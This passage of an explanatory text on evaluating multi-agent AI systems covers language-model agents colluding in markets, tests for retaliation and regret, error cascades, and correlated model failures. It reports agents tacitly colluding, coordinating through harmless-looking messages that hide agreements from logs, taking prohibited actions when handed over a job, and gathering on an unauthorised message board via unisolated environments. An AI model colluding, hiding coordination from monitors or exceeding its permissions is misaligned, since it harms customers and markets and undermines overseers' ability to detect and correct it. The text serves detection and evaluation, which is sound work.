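Firms can also collude by dividing markets between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) studies this in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities, as in the example with a price of 12 − Q. Two language-model agents each run a firm that can sell the same two goods. They can't message each other, and they don't know that the game ends after 50 rounds. The price of each good starts at 100 and falls by 2 for every unit sold, and a unit costs 40 or 50 to make. If every unit costs 40, each firm earns 400 per round by competing in both goods,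 but 450 if each is the only seller of one good.

But firms can specialise without colluding. If one firm can make a good for 40 and the other needs 50, the cheaper firm will sell about 64% of it even when they compete. An evaluator has to compare the agents' market shares with that figure instead of an even split.

The experiment uses models from several providers and compares three conditions: no rules, a ban on collusion in each agent's prompt, and a public "governance graph" that regulates the agents from outside. The ban is the most useful for diagnosis. If agents start competing when their prompts forbid collusion, they were already able to compete, so poor optimisation is a less likely explanation. If their behaviour doesn't change, they may be unable to compete, or they may not recognise what they are doing as collusion.

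### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is scarce because firms rarely disclose what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which gained wide access to pricing algorithms in 2017. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted one from sudden changes in their pricing. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate the effect of the software.

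According to the 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors, adopting the software raised profit margins by 9%, but only for stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. The interaction contrast from the first section is therefore 28 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 28, so the whole effect comes from both stations adopting. If the software had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, it should also have raised margins for stations with no competitors and for those that adopted alone.

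The pattern fits learned retaliation but also other explanations. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's researchers, discuss how a shared software supplier could act as a hub that coordinates its customers. The programs may also have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues (2023) note that field studies like this one typically can't identify the mechanism.

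### Five tests, in order

An evaluator of AI agents can intervene in ways that a researcher studying petrol stations can't. The table shows roughly what to expect from each of the first four tests if two agents in the example market are producing 3 each. Several causes may operate at once.

| Test | Agreement by message | Learned retaliation | Shared model | Poor optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
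| Force one agent to produce 4.5 once | Rival may protest or retaliate | Rival produces more for a while, then returns to 3 | Rival probably stays at 3 | Rival stays at 3 |
| Replace one agent with a competitive one | Other agent moves towards 4 | Other agent moves towards 4 | Other agent adjusts if it notices the change | Other agent stays near 3 |
| Remove the message channel | Both move towards 4 | No change | No change | No change |
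| Mix different models | Little change | Little change, once they have adapted | Both move towards 4 | Change only if the new model is better at the task |

**Forcing one agent to deviate** should come first because it tests directly for retaliation. The harness can use counterfactual replay to change one agent's choice for a single round. The method also applies outside markets. If two code reviewers seem to be approving each other's work too easily, the evaluator can make one reject a faulty change and see whether the other starts rejecting good code in return.

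The evaluator should record what both agents do after a deviation. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) shows that algorithms can learn to punish themselves after deviating, without reacting to the rival's prices. A check that looks only for a response from the rival would miss this. The paper proposes instead retraining one algorithm on its own to see what it learns.

**One test is to replace one agent with a competitive agent**, which always chooses the output that earns the most in the current round. If the remaining agent stays at 3, the replacement produces 4.5. The remaining agent then earns 13.50, although it could earn 14.06 by producing 3.75. If it keeps producing 3 for many rounds, it is probably failing to optimise, because it no longer has a partner to collude with.

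Fish and colleagues did something similar by pairing an agent given their first prompt with one given their second. The first agent charged less than it did against a copy of itself, so it was responding to its partner, but it still charged more than the second agent and earned less. This suggests a mixture of adaptation and poor optimisation, although the second agent's price was also above the competitive level.

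**Removing the communication channel** tests whether the agents' messages help sustain the outcome. If the agents begin to compete, the messages were helping, unless the change comes from losing other information they carried. If nothing changes, the agents didn't need the channel, as in the experiments with GPT-4. A channel can still make matters worse, and Fish and colleagues cite an Andon Labs experiment in which language models used one to collude. Research on covert communication suggests that agents can coordinate through messages that look harmless, so the lack of an agreement in the log doesn't prove that none exists.

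**Mixing different models.** Two copies of a model may both choose 3, without any threat or agreement, because each expects the other to reason as it does. If this is the cause, pairing each with a different model should restore competition. If output stays low, a shared model is a less likely explanation, but different models can share a flaw. Fish and colleagues later found that Claude and Gemini models also tend towards high prices, to varying degrees. Mixing only the prompts, as they did with GPT-4, doesn't test for a shared model.

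**Check each agent's regret.** This test needs only one agent's records, so it also works when the other agents belong to another company. Hartline and colleagues use *calibrated regret*, which is how much more an agent would have earned by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one:

regret = max over f of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(f(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

Here pₜ is the agent's price in round t, uₜ is the profit each possible price would have earned in that round, T is the number of rounds, and f is a rule that swaps one price for another, such as "whenever you charged $6, charge $5". The rivals' prices stay as they were. In the example market, where firms choose outputs instead of prices, an agent that always produces 3 against a rival's 3 has a regret of 20.25 − 18 = 2.25 per round, while one that produces 4 against a rival's 4 has zero regret.

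An agent has to try other prices occasionally to estimate what they would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show that good algorithms can do this at little cost. Their test also lets agents act alike for legitimate reasons. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then.

The audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) calculates the highest calibrated regret consistent with the data. A simpler test would compare the agent's earnings with what it would have earned from the best single fixed price. The paper shows that this test is too weak, because an algorithm can pass it and still be manipulated by a rival into charging high prices.

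High regret doesn't distinguish between the four explanations, since an agent that keeps producing 3 units passes up the same 2.25 in profit whether it is honouring an agreement, fearing retaliation, copying its twin or making a mistake. Low regret is more informative because it counts against all four, but only if the evaluator knows the agent's costs. Suppose each unit cost 3 to make instead of nothing. Two honest competitors would then produce 3 units each, with no regret. A colluding agent could therefore pass the audit by behaving as though its unit cost were 3, and the evaluator could not detect this from its prices alone.

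## Tracing cascades to their origin and spread

Pricing programs can also drive up a price without retaliation, an agreement or any benefit to their owners. In April 2011, two of them raised the price of a book about flies to more than $23 million. This was a cascade, a failure that starts in one place and spreads or grows as agents respond to one another.

An investigator should ask three questions about a cascade: where it began, why it spread or grew, and which check should have stopped it. Suppose a research agent misreads a figure, a manager agent sends the figure to eight colleagues, and a reviewer approves the final report without checking the figure. The research agent started the cascade, the manager's broadcast spread it, and the reviewer failed to stop it, so each may need a different fix.

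### The $23 million book

The biologist Michael Eisen discovered the book when a member of his lab tried to buy a copy. Eisen (2011) reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54 and new ones at $1,730,045.91. Only two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, had new copies. Eisen watched their prices for a week and found that once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's.

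If bordeebook's price is p, one full round changes it to

1.270589 × 0.9983 × p ≈ 1.268p,

a rise of about 27% a day. When profnath's copy cost $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule put the other at about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds multiply that by 10.8, which gives $23.7 million. The recorded peak was $23,698,655.93 on April 18, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), so the two rules explain the whole climb.

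Prices grew because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. Neither rule makes prices grow by itself. If a competitor's price were fixed, profnath's program would stay just below that price and bordeebook's would stay 27% above it. Both rules make some business sense, since a seller might undercut a rival slightly, or charge extra because it has to buy the book before supplying it.

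The starting price hardly matters, because any price would have grown. A limit on what either program could charge, or on what Amazon would list, would have stopped the growth. According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, someone at profnath eventually cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed to $134.97. This corrected the price but not the cause. If profnath had gone back to its old rule, the price would have passed its old peak after 51 more rounds.

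A large enough change to the rules would also have worked. If bordeebook's rule had stayed the same, profnath would have had to charge less than 79% of bordeebook's price to stop the growth. A price cap in either program would have contained the failure without changing either rule.

### The Flash Crash

The book had two sellers with simple rules, but most cascades involve more parties, and their origins can be disputed. In the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, US share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Investigators have since examined three possible causes.

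The official report, which the two US market regulators published that September, emphasised one large sell order. A mutual fund company was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its program to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover.

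In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Regulators said Sarao's orders had contributed to the excess of sell orders that day, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. But according to the prosecutors' own timeline, he had switched off his main spoofing program minutes before the steepest part of the fall.

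Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors studied the high-frequency traders, using records of every trade in these contracts on that day and the three days before. The traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The researchers concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash, although their response to the heavy selling made the price swings worse.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it left open |
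|---|---|---|
| Times and sizes of orders | Who sold how much, and in what sequence | Whether prices would have held without the large order |
| Sarao's guilty plea | That he placed deceptive orders on purpose | Whether the crash would have happened without them |
| Comparison with earlier days | Whether the high-frequency traders behaved unusually | Whether their usual behaviour was needed for the crash |

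The unchanged behaviour in the last row is evidence that the traders didn't start the crash, but it doesn't rule out that they spread it. The two booksellers' programs also behaved the same on April 18 as on every other day. Settling the question would require re-running the market with one party removed. Nobody can do that with the real traders of 2010, but an evaluator can re-run a team of AI agents without one of its members.

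### How many agents one error reaches

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person infects. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply the idea to agents. In the simplest case,

R = d × q,

where d is the number of agents that one affected agent passes the error to before something corrects or isolates it, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the error. If R is below 1, the cascade dies out after reaching 1/(1 − R) agents on average, including the first.

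Suppose each agent with a wrong figure messages four others, and each recipient has a 20% chance of adopting it. Each affected agent then passes the error to an average of R = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 others, and the error reaches five agents on average, including the first. With six recipients, R is 1.2, and the error can keep spreading until no unaffected agents remain. If teaching the agents to check figures lowers the chance of adoption to 10%, R drops to 0.6 and the average cascade shrinks to 2.5 agents.

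An agent that rarely starts an error can still be prone to adopting one. Wu, Ying and colleagues gave four model configurations 20 tasks each and counted how often they carried out a prohibited action. The rate was 0% to 5% on normal tasks, but 40% to 95% when the models took over a job in which a previous agent was about to take that action. They were more likely to take the action in this situation than when directly asked to do so. The experiment measures only one handoff, so it is evidence about q but not about d or R.

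Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, counted the agents that adopted an error directly from its source. They gave a false claim to one of six copies of grok-4.3 and varied how many of the others each copy could message.

| Colleagues each agent can message | Adopted directly from the source | Share of those exposed that adopted | Other agents affected in the end |
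|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1/3 | 33% |

Extra links spread the claim only by exposing more agents to it. The experiment practically fixed the adoption rate at one third, so the rate doesn't measure how gullible the model is. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own source and one for the false claim, and always trusted the higher score. The false claim scored 80%, and two of the six private sources scored lower.

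The last row also shows that in a small team, the reproduction number R describes early growth, not the final size of the cascade. Each agent had five links, and the source converted 1.67 agents on average, but the cascade stopped there because every agent had already seen the claim and made its one decision. A few contained errors are also not evidence that R is below 1, because chance can keep an error from spreading even when R is above 1. In simulations by Niu and colleagues with 32 agents and an R of 1.2, the error reached seven or more agents in only about 20% of runs.

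Cutting links also makes it harder for agents to correct one another. In one of Niu and colleagues' calculations, each agent is right 65% of the time and needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If agents adopt errors readily enough, R is 1.28 at 16 links, so no network can both reach 90% accuracy and keep R below 1. The calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes, and extra links help less if agents tend to make the same ones.

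### Faulty agents in different structures

In a one-way chain, each agent has only one recipient, so R can't exceed 1, but the error can still reach the final product. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Spark to Fire* that a planted error spread to about 92% of the agents in a chain. They also planted an outdated notice about a data source in teams built with six popular frameworks. In five of the six, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer.

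How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central manager, an error planted with the manager reached the whole team, while one planted with a worker reached 15.9% of the team in one framework and 9.7% in the other. Counting the large cascades each agent starts would therefore rank managers first even if they made no more mistakes than workers.

These infection rates probably overstate the danger from ordinary mistakes. In the six-framework test, Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which agents have good reason to trust, and a reviewer may have had nothing to check it against. They also report that correcting the error at step 6 instead of step 2 raised the number of "polluted rounds" from 1.0 to 3.9. This measure counts material produced before the correction, so it would rise with any delay and doesn't show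 that late corrections are less likely to work.

An older experiment used mistakes that other agents could in principle detect. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems (where work passes from one agent to the next), 10.5% in flat systems (where agents talk as equals) and 5.5% in hierarchical systems.

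The hierarchy itself may not explain the advantage, because the systems also differed in their roles and number of agents. In one linear system the faulty agent was the only coder, while in one hierarchical system it was one of two debaters, so the judge always had another answer to choose from. This redundancy may be the reason. A fairer test would keep the same agents and roles and change only which agents can communicate with each other.

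Some planted errors improved the results. In one case, a second agent noticed the planted bug and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an older, unnoticed bug. An error's effect on the final score therefore isn't a reliable measure of how far it spread.

Huang and colleagues also tested checks. A faulty coder lowered one linear system's score on programming tasks from 76.2 to 43.3. Adding an inspector that read and corrected every message raised the score to 74.4, and combining the inspector with instructions for every agent to challenge what it received raised it to 75.0. The faulty coder was still in the system, so most of the damage had depended on the lack of a check.

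### An amplification figure that doesn't measure spread

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. These figures come from 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. They do not measure cascades, because the independent agents exchanged no messages and so could not pass errors to one another.

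The effect on failed tasks was far smaller. The last column below is calculated from the study's average success rates.

| Structure | Reported error amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Independent teams failed about 18% more often than a single agent, while the other three structures did about as well as a single agent. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure had no significant association with performance (p = 0.66). The independent teams' problem was that their outputs went straight into the final answer without being compared or checked.

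### Finding where the error started

The log-reading methods described earlier trace an error back through the messages. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, instead measure how each agent responds to bad input. They run the same task with and without an error, score how much each agent's input and output change, and combine these scores along the team's message links to predict how strongly the error affects the final output. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler method that ignored the steps in between.

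To find the origin of a cascade, investigators subtract from each agent's decline the part explained by declines in upstream agents. Suppose agent A passes work to B, and B passes it to C. B's work gets worse by 0.50 and C's by 0.55, and earlier measurements show that a decline at B normally carries over to C in full. C's own contribution is only 0.05, so the search should start with B, although C changed more.

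When researchers disabled one agent, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent with the largest change. Restoring the selected agent's original instructions raised the team's accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% it achieved without the fault. The method needs a matching run without the fault, so it is better suited to planned tests than to unexpected failures in real use.

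### Spread or common cause

All these methods assume that the error spread from one agent to another. When five agents repeat the same false claim, they may have copied it from one another, or each may have reached it separately because of the same bad input or the same flaw in their shared model. The most direct test is to give isolated copies of the model the same input and see whether they make the same error. The table uses invented figures to show three possible results for five copies.

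| Explanation | One copy alone gives the wrong answer | All five give it when isolated | All five give it when connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 30% | 28% | 29% |
| Spread | 30% | 0.2% | 29% |
| Both | 30% | 14% | 29% |

A copy working alone is wrong equally often in every row, so telling the explanations apart requires measuring how often the isolated copies are wrong together. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong in 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, of runs. The copies should receive the input as it stood before any agent had replied, since later messages may already contain the error.

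Yu, Lu and colleagues tested six kinds of team, either putting an error in the input that all the agents shared or giving it to just one agent. Errors in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while the same kind of error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. So when a whole team repeats a mistake, the shared input is a sensible place to look first.

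The copies also have to be isolated. Wu, Ying and colleagues started two supposedly separate environments with the default settings of a common tool for testing coding agents, and found that one could read the other's files over a shared network. Turning off the network prevented this.

Such hidden channels are one possible explanation for an incident in which OpenAI agents with separate tasks gathered on an unauthorised message board with roughly 1,200 participants. Other possibilities are that the agents had common instructions, found the board independently, or read about it on the public web. Wu, Ying and colleagues point out that the agents' presence on the board isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If isolated copies with the same tasks also found the board, the agents would not have needed to tell one another about it.

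### How alike different models fail

The forecasting result in the first section came from this kind of isolation test. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports that the correlation between copies varied by model, from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral.

Different models also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

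Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions are harder. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives every question its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

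That doesn't prove that the models are independent. The analysis estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, and the correlation emerged only as models from other companies were added. Whether models appear independent therefore depends on the baseline and on which models are compared.

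An evaluator can often leave that dispute aside, because a hard question and a shared misconception are both causes that the agents have in common. The difference matters when choosing a repair, since adding a different model can help with a misconception that only some models have, but not with a question that is too hard for all of them.

Voting is a weak check against such errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

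Reviewers have the same weakness. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. To find out why a reviewer missed an error, an evaluator can show it the faulty work again without the team's discussion. If the reviewer still approves the work, it probably lacks the necessary knowledge or shares the misconception, and a different model or an outside source might help. If it now catches the error, the discussion is the more likely cause of the earlier miss, and the reviewer should see the work before the other agents' opinions.
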